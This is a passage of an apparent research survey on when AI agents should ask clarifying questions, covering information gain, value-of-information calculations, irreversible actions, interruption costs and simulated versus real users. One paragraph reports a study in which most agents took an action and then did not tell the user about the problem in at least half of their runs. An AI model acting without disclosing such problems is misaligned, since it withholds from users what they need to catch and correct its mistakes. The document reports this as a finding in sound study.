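*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to choose a question with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is uncertain, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But it would be almost as uncertain (0.88 bits) if the player already knew who the person was, so the question gains only 0.01 bits of information. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 bits if the player knew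 who the person was, so that question gains 0.80 bits.

An "I don't know" has the same effect. Suppose the office worker can always say which quarter they mean, but has a 50% chance of replying "I don't know" to "Gross or net?", whichever figure they need. The possible answers are gross (0.35), net (0.15) and "I don't know" (0.5), with an entropy of 1.44 bits. An agent that scored questions by the entropy of the answer would prefer this question to the one about the quarter, which scores 0.97 bits. But "I don't know" leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so the expected gain is only 0.44 bits, half of the 0.88 bits the question would provide if the worker always knew the answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such replies as random noise and leave them out, which would score the question at 0.88 bits. Sometimes the user means "I don't mind", so either figure will do, but a measure of uncertainty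 about intent doesn't capture that.

Choudhury and colleagues tested how much the subtraction matters in full games of Twenty Questions about 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three categories and six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the model chose each question | Games won |
|---|---|
| Wrote one question and asked it | 30% |
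| Picked from candidate questions by its own judgment | 39% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 58% |
| Highest gain, after the subtraction | 71% |

The last two methods differ only in the subtraction, which needs no extra model calls. In another test, the model asked simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films, and choosing questions by the entropy of the answer was no better than letting the model write its own. Answers about taste are hard to predict even from a description of the person, so the subtraction matters more. The team, like Kobalczyk and colleagues, used models that are now old, and newer ones may choose better questions unaided.

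Even occasional wrong answers can make a question much less informative. If the office worker names the wrong quarter 10% of the time, the expected information gain from asking about it falls from 0.97 to 0.51 bits. An agent that allows for such mistakes would still give the fiscal quarter a 7% probability after hearing "calendar". An agent that rules it out can't correct the mistake if the worker misspoke.

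Chi and colleagues saw errors of this kind build up. When their system updated its probabilities after every answer, the right book tended to move down the ranking as the conversation went on. With randomly chosen questions, the right book finished at the top in 27% of searches, compared with 42% when the system instead summarized the whole conversation as a new search query. The researchers attributed the difference to inaccurate or misread answers, whose effect on the probabilities was hard to undo. Most tests of question selection use cooperative simulated users, so they probably understate this problem. The vague and contradictory users that Luo and colleagues simulate would be a harder test.

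### A poor belief, or one that omits the right interpretation

The gain also depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. In the animal game, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.1 after ten questions when Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted each sampled animal by the model's own probability for it, and 6.2 when they weighted all animals equally. Choudhury and colleagues likewise found that models put too much probability on a few candidates, and their method also weights all candidates equally.

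Equal weights discard useful information if some interpretations are more likely than others. In the sales example, they would give both questions a gain of 1 bit, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Qiu and colleagues did slightly better with the model's probabilities than with a version that ignored them (76.6% against 73.4%, a difference of about nine queries). The tasks may explain the different results. Researchers picked the animals arbitrarily, so a model's estimates of what is typical helped little, whereas people who query a database often mean the usual thing.

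If the right interpretation isn't among the candidates, even the best question only separates wrong ones. This is probably why Qiu and colleagues' system still returned the wrong data for almost a quarter of requests, even though a simulator answered its questions in line with the correct query. The system only discards queries from its original set. Active Task Disambiguation samples new solutions after each answer, so an interpretation that was missing at first can appear later. Tool definitions and databases avoid the problem when they list every possibility, as Chi and colleagues' database did. For an open-ended request, the agent can add "or something else?" to its question.

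Candidates also have to fit what the user has already said. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. Their method checks each candidate against those answers and drops any that conflict. Without this check, the success rate in Twenty Questions fell from 71% to 27%, slightly lower than when the gain wasn't calculated at all.

### Why not list every option?

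If information gain were all that mattered, the agent should list every interpretation and ask the user to pick one. For the sales report, asking "Calendar gross, calendar net, fiscal gross or fiscal net?" gains 1.85 bits, the most any question can gain.

Asking the user to choose from a list of every candidate may be reasonable when there are four short options. With 20 candidate programs, the user would have to read and compare them all, which Kobalczyk and colleagues call neither natural nor user-friendly. Doubling the number of options also adds only one bit of information when the options are equally likely. The researchers therefore recommend questions with a few possible answers that split the solutions evenly.

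The formula can express this preference because it subtracts a penalty from each question's gain. But in the experiments every question has the same penalty, so the score would not stop the agent from choosing the full list if the model proposed it. With GPT-4o-mini on the coding benchmark APPS, the success rate rose to 87% when users supplied the correct output, compared with 75% when they only confirmed or rejected a result. The score gives both kinds of question the same penalty, even though working out the correct output of a competition program by hand takes far more effort than saying yes or no.

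## Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

An agent can rank questions by information gain, but whether the best one is worth asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much the question would burden the user.

The simplest case has two interpretations. The likelier one has probability p, acting on the wrong one costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. An agent that acts now is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that asks loses c. It should therefore ask when

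(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/L. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time and a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix. The agent should then act only if it is more than 95% sure. At 90%, acting has an expected loss of two minutes, twice the cost of asking.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit every task

The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a question costs 1, the rule gives:

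| Cost of a mistake | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

In the first row the agent never needs to ask, since the likelier of two interpretations always has a probability of at least 50%.

Suppose an agent acts when it is more than 90% confident and asks otherwise. It is 80% sure which of two folders should hold a draft, and a mistake would cost 2. It asks, which costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of only 0.4. Later it is 92% sure which of two databases to delete, and a mistake would cost 200. It goes ahead without asking, with an expected loss of 16. A higher threshold would prevent the second error but produce more needless questions about folders.

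*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the same confidence threshold can lead an agent to ask too many questions in one task and too few in another. The agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for diagnosing a patient correctly, lost 0.05 points per question, and stopped asking once it was 90% confident. In the animal game, it had the right answer after eight questions but was only 55% confident, so it asked nine more and lost another 0.45 points. In the diagnosis, it passed 90% after nine questions and named the wrong illness, while an agent that took the stakes into account asked four more and got it right. This is a single case chosen as an illustration.

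### Earlier systems

Researchers applied this reasoning to software assistants long before language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

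Horvitz gave doing nothing, asking, and acting two utilities each, one for a user who wants the service and one for a user who doesn't, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the right behavior has a utility of 1, the wrong behavior 0, and asking first 0.8 whether or not the user wants the service. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

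These thresholds change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window is then more annoying, and falls on a large screen, where the window gets in the way less. When LookOut couldn't identify a specific time in the message, it did less, showing the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment.

LookOut considered one possible goal at a time. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used expected value to choose among several questions. In their example, someone on a technical forum wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking what make of wifi card they have wouldn't help anyone solve the problem. Asking whether they run a particular build of Ubuntu would probably get a "no", which helps little. Asking which version they have is better, because they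 can answer and the answer is useful.

For each post, Rao and Daumé's system collected candidate questions and answers from ten similar posts. It scored each question by multiplying the probability of each answer by how complete the post would be with that answer added, then summing the results. They built a dataset of about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange forums and had experts judge the candidate questions for 500 of them. For 27.7% of posts, at least one of two experts considered the system's top question the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers removed the question that a reader had originally asked, the neural models did about equally well, so the evidence for the calculation itself is weak. The system also had no penalty for asking, so it could rank questions but could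 not conclude that none was worth asking.

### Value of information

The value of information combines the two ideas. It is the average improvement in the result that an answer would bring, before subtracting the cost of asking. If V is the expected utility of the best action available, then:

value of a question = [P(answer 1) × V(after answer 1) + P(answer 2) × V(after answer 2) + …] − V(now)

The agent subtracts the cost of each question from its value and asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

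In the sales example, the probabilities were 0.4 for calendar gross, 0.2 for calendar net, 0.3 for fiscal gross and 0.1 for fiscal net. Suppose we rate the harm from using the wrong quarter at 1, because the worker will spot it and can fix it quickly. We rate the harm from using the wrong sales measure at 10, because the board might act on the figure. If both are wrong, the total is 11.

The best guess is gross sales for the calendar quarter. It has the wrong quarter with probability 0.4 and the wrong measure with probability 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.4. The other three guesses have expected losses of 3.6, 7.4 and 7.6.

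If the agent asks about the quarter, it will get the quarter right but still choose gross sales, which has a 0.3 probability of being the wrong measure. That leaves an expected loss of 3.0. If it asks about gross or net instead, it will get the measure right but still choose the calendar quarter, which leaves an expected loss of 0.4.

| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Value | Value minus a cost of 0.5 | Information gain |
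|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or fiscal quarter? | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.971 bits |
| Gross or net? | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.881 bits |

The question about the quarter has the higher information gain, but the question about the measure is worth more than seven times as much. At a cost of 0.5 per question, the agent asks "Gross or net?" and then decides whether to ask about the quarter too. If the answer is "gross", the calendar quarter has a probability of 0.4/0.7, and a second question would save 0.43. If the answer is "net", it would save 0.33. Both savings are less than the 0.5 cost of asking, so the agent acts without a second question. Its total expected cost is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, compared with 3.4 for acting at once and 1.0 for asking both questions. A single question that lists all four interpretations would be better if it cost the user less than 0.9.

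A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, describe a candy maker who has to choose a blend of ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

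The value of information can't be negative if the agent's probabilities are right, since the agent could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are the same if the agent is scored only on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's true intent.

Models don't seem to rank questions this way by default. Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and scheduling staff, in which a simulated human operator knows facts that are missing from the records. An optimization program works out which facts affect the best plan. Many of these are paired with a fact that sounds just as important but makes no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline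 doesn't.

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting a plan. On larger tasks, this small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of them despite asking roughly 11 questions per task. Across all tasks, 58% of its first plans could not be carried out, the lowest share among the four models tested.

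### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues have a language model supply the quantities in the formula, with no extra training. At each turn, the agent:

1. gives each possible intent a probability;
2. writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions;
3. predicts how a user with each intent would answer each question;
4. re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer and finds the best action in each case;
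5. averages the results, then subtracts the expected utility of acting now and the cost of the question;
6. asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is above zero.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, in four domains. The agent identified one of 100 animals, diagnosed one of 15 diseases, chose the flight a user would prefer, and shopped for products after the researchers removed details from the request. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each setting, while their own method needed no tuning.

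They report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's results with question costs subtracted. The first row appears to combine ten animal games with one diagnosis.

| Task and cost per question | Value of information | Best fixed number of questions | Best confidence threshold | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 0.70 |
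| Animals and diagnosis, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 0.70 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The count of 18 seems high, since some alternative scored higher in at least five conditions in the paper's tables, although three of those differences were small. The largest reported advantage is also uncertain. For Gemini on animals and diagnosis at a cost of 0.05, the method leads by 1.36 points in one table but only 0.26 in another. Still, no alternative was consistently better, and a developer who doesn't know the best threshold in advance can use the method without having to find it.

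The method didn't always respond much to the cost. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini's average number of questions per animal game fell from 8.5 to 4.2, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

### Requests without a fixed list of answers

In REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a model proposes and weights hypotheses about the user's intent, so the method doesn't need a known list of possibilities, as there is for animals, diseases or flights. For a question-answering task, it uses five hypotheses. The model then writes five candidate questions and simulates one reply to each question under each hypothesis. After each simulated reply, it updates the hypotheses, drafts an answer and scores the draft against them.

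REVOIR calculates the cost of a message from its word count. The user sets one word budget for reading a message and another for writing one. A message within its budget has a cost of 0. Above the budget, the cost rises steadily, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. With a reading budget of 100 words, a 150-word message has a cost of 0.5. This discourages long questions, but under the paper's definition, any number of short questions with short replies would have no cost.

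The first test, CondAmbigQA, has ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user. With GPT-5.4-mini, choosing questions by information gain or by an entropy threshold gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's but required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's answers scored between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the word budgets. An ordinary agent that reasons before each step scored 0.54, and a model that answered directly scored 0.49. REVOIR therefore improved little on the ordinary agent here, though it used four to eight times as many tokens.

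Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than by using any of the methods that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize length, so covering every interpretation didn't lower its score. A long answer might still be a problem for some users, such as someone listening to it while driving.

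The second test, ADAPT, has a household agent cook meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

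These results provide little evidence about weighing questions against mistakes, because each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The reduction in questions must have come mostly from predicting that further answers wouldn't improve the meal. REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went.

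More reasoning didn't produce the same behavior on its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agents at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" level they asked very few questions. Their answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers think the models spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request.

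### Acting first and being corrected

The calculation so far has treated the cost of a mistake as fixed, but a user who sees a wrong result can often correct it. If a correction costs k, including the time to notice the problem, explain it and wait for a new result, then acting first has an expected cost of (1 − p)k. With p = 0.7, k = 2 and c = 1, that is 0.6, compared with 1 for asking. Acting first is better here even though a correction costs twice as much as a question, because the user has to make a correction only when the guess is wrong.

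This works only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose the user notices with probability d and an unnoticed mistake costs L. The expected cost of acting first is then:

(1 − p) × [d × k + (1 − d) × L]

If L is 20 and the user notices nine mistakes out of ten, the expected cost rises from 0.6 to 1.14, and asking becomes better. A mistake in a figure that looks finished is easy to miss. Acting first therefore suits a visible choice, such as the color of a heading, better than the choice between gross and net sales.

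REVOIR includes possible corrections in its estimate of the value of acting. On CondAmbigQA, with Llama 3.1 8B and the largest word budgets, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final, but only 2.6 when the user could correct it, and it then received 1.3 corrections. The version that used information gain changed little, from 9.1 questions to 8.5, and received 1.7 corrections. With the smallest budgets, allowing corrections halved REVOIR's questions to 1.0, but the total number of exchanges, including corrections, was slightly higher than when the first answer was final.

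Corrections from real people are less helpful than those from simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the information the agent needed to fix it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard user simulator. The agent often recovered anyway, and the share of impossible plans fell from 33% for first plans to 8% for final ones. But these people had a tool that checked each plan, and users without one would presumably miss more mistakes.

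Corrections can also take several steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) observed people supervising an agent and found a recurring sequence in which they checked the result, searched the agent's history for the error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work. In three trials, participants saw that something was wrong but didn't find the first error, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

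The case for acting first depends most on whether anyone can undo the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the outside world | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Always something |
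| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | No acceptable remedy |

An irreversible action can't be corrected afterwards, so the full loss L replaces k in the formula. With L = 20 and p = 0.7, acting first has an expected cost of 6, so a question that costs 1 is clearly worthwhile. The loss may also be larger than it looks. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which later corrections are possible, so its cost includes everything that follows from it. For example, if an agent books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city, the hotel and the meetings may have to change too.

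Some agents act more freely when they can undo an action, but they don't reliably give the user a chance to object. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* reran some of its tests on 13 agents with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one test, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If the user never hears about a reversible mistake, it may do as much harm as an irreversible one.

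### Who sets the costs

The rule needs numbers for the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake, and in most experiments the researchers choose them. LookOut had default utilities, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly. REVOIR's word budgets are easier to understand, but a word count doesn't measure how hard a question is to answer or how much it interrupts. Studies of the burden on people measure both directly.

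In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model's instructions state a numerical cost for each question it asks and each word of its final answer. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when the cost per question is 5 but not when it is 15. If answering several readings of the request at once would add 30 words and raise accuracy by 10 points, it should do so when the cost per word is less than a third of a point. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, didn't adjust its behavior to these costs when the researchers only explained the goal and gave examples, even if it reasoned first. After training, it adjusted even to costs that hadn't appeared in training. The researchers don't settle how to set the costs, but suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback.

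Rough cost estimates are often enough. Only the ratios between costs matter, because multiplying every cost by the same amount doesn't change the decision. In the sales example, asking "Gross or net?" saves 0.3 times the cost of a wrong measure. If the question costs 0.5, the agent should ask whenever that mistake costs more than about 1.7, so estimates of 5 and 50 lead to the same decision.

The person who answers a question may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. For example, an office worker loses a minute by answering, but if the agent guesses instead of asking, a board may make its decision with the wrong figure. An agent that considers only the consequences for the worker will ask too rarely.

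### When the estimates are wrong

Like information gain, the value of information depends on the agent's probabilities. Suppose the loss from a mistake is 20, the loss from asking a question is 1, and an agent says it is 97% sure. It estimates that acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.6, so it acts. If it is right only 85% of the time when it says it is 97% sure, the true expected loss is 3, and it should have asked. Overconfident agents like this one ask too little, and underconfidence has the opposite effect.

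High stakes make this worse because they push the threshold close to 100%. When a mistake is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the agent has to distinguish 99% confidence from 99.9%, and few confidence estimates are that precise. Dong and colleagues compared their models' stated probabilities with how often the top guess was right. The two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where errors mattered more.

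In a series of their tests on animals and diagnosis with Gemini, the method scored −0.96 at a question cost of 0.20, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, a method that asks only when the answer is worth more than the question costs shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so this one probably overestimated what the answers were worth. One reason may be that it picks the highest of several uncertain scores, which is more likely than the others to be too high by chance.

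REVOIR coped fairly well with one kind of error in its model of the user, which didn't allow for evasive replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dodge a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested when the first answer was final. The test didn't include confident but wrong replies from the user.

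### Looking one question ahead

Both methods calculate the value of a question as if the agent would act right after the answer. As a result, an agent may stop asking too early when it would need two answers to change its decision.

Suppose the office worker says, "Send the report to the board if it's ready." The report is ready only if the finance team and the director have both approved it, and the worker knows whether they have. The two approvals are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. Sending a finished report has a utility of 3, sending an unfinished one has a utility of −4, and waiting has a utility of 0. If the agent knows nothing about the approvals, it should wait. If it learns that finance has approved, sending has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so it should still wait. The same is true if it learns only that the director has approved. Asking about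 either approval alone therefore has a value of zero, because the answer can't change what the agent does.

Together, though, the two answers have a value of 0.75, because both are "yes" with probability 0.25 and the agent then gains 3. If each question costs 0.2, the agent should ask about finance first and about the director only if the first answer is "yes". The expected cost is 0.3, so the net gain is 0.45. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain.

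In an Ask2Decide task with two vehicles, a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, it can lose 14% of the best plan's value by not knowing the rule. In contrast, the time by which vehicle 1 must return matters a lot at first but hardly at all once the agent knows the rest.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain why no simple fix exists. For many measures, each new observation helps less than the one before, so picking the best next observation each time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. The value of information doesn't follow this pattern, because it can take several observations to justify a different action.

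Checking every sequence of questions would be exact, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) proposes an approximate method for medical diagnosis. If no single test is worth its cost, the method ranks the tests by value minus cost and checks whether the first two together are worth their cost, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the method recommends starting with the first test. Applied to the report, it would find that the two questions are worth asking together.

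It is unclear how often the problem matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which looking only one test ahead didn't noticeably reduce a program's accuracy in diagnosing congenital heart disease. Looking only one step ahead may do more harm in agents' tasks when several missing facts interact, as they do in Ask2Decide's harder planning problems.

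## What a question costs the person who must answer it

The rule for when to ask uses one number for the cost of a question, but that number has several parts. An office worker who gets the question "Gross or net?" has to read it and work out the answer, which may mean opening last quarter's report. The worker also has to interrupt other work and refocus on it afterward. If the agent waits for an answer, the sales report arrives later. A worker who keeps getting needless questions may also stop trusting the agent.

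Most methods don't measure any of this. Researchers choose a number instead, and their choice can change whether the agent asks. In the earlier example of a one-minute question and a 20-minute mistake, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. If the question takes up ten minutes because the worker loses track of other work, the threshold falls to 50%, and an agent with two interpretations should never ask.

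### Switching attention

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured the effects of interruptions on 48 people, mostly German university students. Each participant played a human resources manager and had three batches of 12 emails to answer. They worked on one batch without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either about staff or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

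People answered the emails faster when they were interrupted, taking 20.3 to 20.6 minutes, excluding the interruptions, compared with 22.8 without them. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But their reported stress rose from 6.9 to between 9.1 and 9.5 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Questions about staff, which were related to the work, disrupted them about as much as unrelated questions. An agent's question may therefore be disruptive even if it concerns the user's current work, although the supervisor's questions didn't help with the task, whereas a good clarifying question would.

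The timing of an interruption also affects how annoying it is. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students who were editing text, summarizing videos or searching the web. A news item filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it. Each student did every kind of task under four conditions: with interruptions at predicted good moments (such as just after finishing a correction), at predicted bad moments (such as while typing), at random moments, or with no interruptions. Annoyance was 56% lower at the good moments than at the bad ones, and 43% lower than at random moments.

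Estimates of how long people take to recover from an interruption vary widely. *Now where was I again?* (Medical Xpress, 2009) describes Cardiff University research in which even a five-second interruption slowed the next step of a simple computer task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. *EditFlow* (2026) cites an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The 2008 experiment does not support that last figure, since people who faced a question every two minutes still answered 12 emails in about 20 minutes. Studies also disagree about the direction of the effects. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the opposite pattern to the 2008 experiment, with longer task times but no effect on stress. No single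 constant can represent the effect of switching attention, so a developer who needs one would have to measure it for their own users and tasks.

### How people react to an assistant's questions

The interruptions in these experiments came from outside the task, whereas *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant's questions about the task itself. In the study, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two options that spelled out a benefit and a drawback. Everyone then received three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

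People didn't find the questions burdensome, rating the extra effort at 2.8 on average on a seven-point scale. They also felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked the answers less.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
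| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Among people who had answered questions, the effect was strongest for the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the assistant's flawed answers when the error was in one of those parts, and 43% when it was elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock personally, follow that preference, and recommend a lock that arrives after the deadline. The user sees the preference in the answer and may assume the rest is right.

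Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the answers fitted these people's preferences better. The experiment can't separate the effect of that better fit from the effect of being asked. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how long people took to answer the questions, so it's unclear whether those people saved time overall.

General trust in the assistant didn't differ between the groups. This is little evidence about needless questions, because two researchers had selected the questions for relevance. Agents are less selective. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated people, only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been confirmations that the user had asked for. Still,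 needless questions are the most likely to reduce users' trust in an agent, and the experiment on everyday decisions didn't test them. It didn't test waiting either, since the participants were at the screen with nothing else to do.

### Answers that are missing, wrong or partial

A question can also take the user's time without giving the agent what it needs, because sometimes the user doesn't know the answer yet. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) discusses descriptions such as "original", which could refer to an essay's ideas, style or structure. It points out that people may notice such distinctions only after seeing how a system applies their description. If an agent asks before then, the user may just guess.

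Other answers are definite but wrong. In a typical failure from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. An agent succeeded when it received the original request and asked nothing. Overall, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such an answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

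Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, provides the best evidence on partial answers because real people gave some of them. Only the operator knows certain facts, such as that a truck broke down that morning or that a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" The agent then submits a plan, which it can revise twice if the operator rejects it.

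In 79 sessions, 19 people worked on 22 of the 43 tasks with an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their 321 replies were short, averaging 24 characters without spaces and punctuation. When replying to a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time and only rejected the plan or hinted at the problem. A standard simulator left out that fact 7% of the time.

These people had more help than most users get. Besides the automatic check of each plan, they had the missing facts on the screen and a tool that pointed to the fact a question was about. The researchers wanted them to answer as readily as an expert would. Users who have to remember or find the facts would probably leave out more.

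The agents also chose their questions poorly, and a question about an irrelevant fact takes as much of the operator's time as a useful one. When four models received all the facts at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask, the range was 58% to 98%. The models learned slightly more of the facts that changed the best plan (39% to 52%) than of similar-sounding facts that didn't (32% to 41%), but these figures include facts the operator volunteered. Counting only facts the models had asked about, the ranges were 36% to 39% and 27% to 31%.

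Those ranges cover the three models that asked regularly. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked only 0.6 questions per task, and 98% of its first plans were impossible. After the operator's rejections, 58% were still impossible. Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on the user, who may have to check and reject the agent's work instead.

### What simulated users leave out

To make their simulated operator more realistic, Tang and colleagues built a second simulator that imitates the human sessions. At each turn, it is as likely to reject a plan, give a hint or answer briefly as people were in those sessions. The table compares both simulators with people on the 22 tasks.

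| | People | Standard simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were the best possible | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

The calibrated simulator's replies resemble people's partly because it copies their rates. Its results show that an agent can end up doing about as well with a less forthcoming user. The agent's first plan was impossible more often with the standard simulator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions), perhaps because people gave slightly more facts per reply. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. The standard simulator therefore made the agent look worse at asking than it was with people, and slightly better at fixing its plan.

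In customer-service tests, agents seem to perform better with simulated users than with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered information and tolerated the agents' errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real users' turns.

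Some simulators are cooperative by design. The one Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for factual questions has access to the intended meaning of its request and answers in one sentence. In part of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the simulator replies with the exact details the researchers removed from the request, so even a vague question can get a complete answer.

Simulated users also don't lose patience as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase records and found that simulators can't represent how willingness declines in the particular people who lose interest. Researchers can count an agent's questions in a test with simulated users, but they can't tell from it when a real person would have stopped answering.

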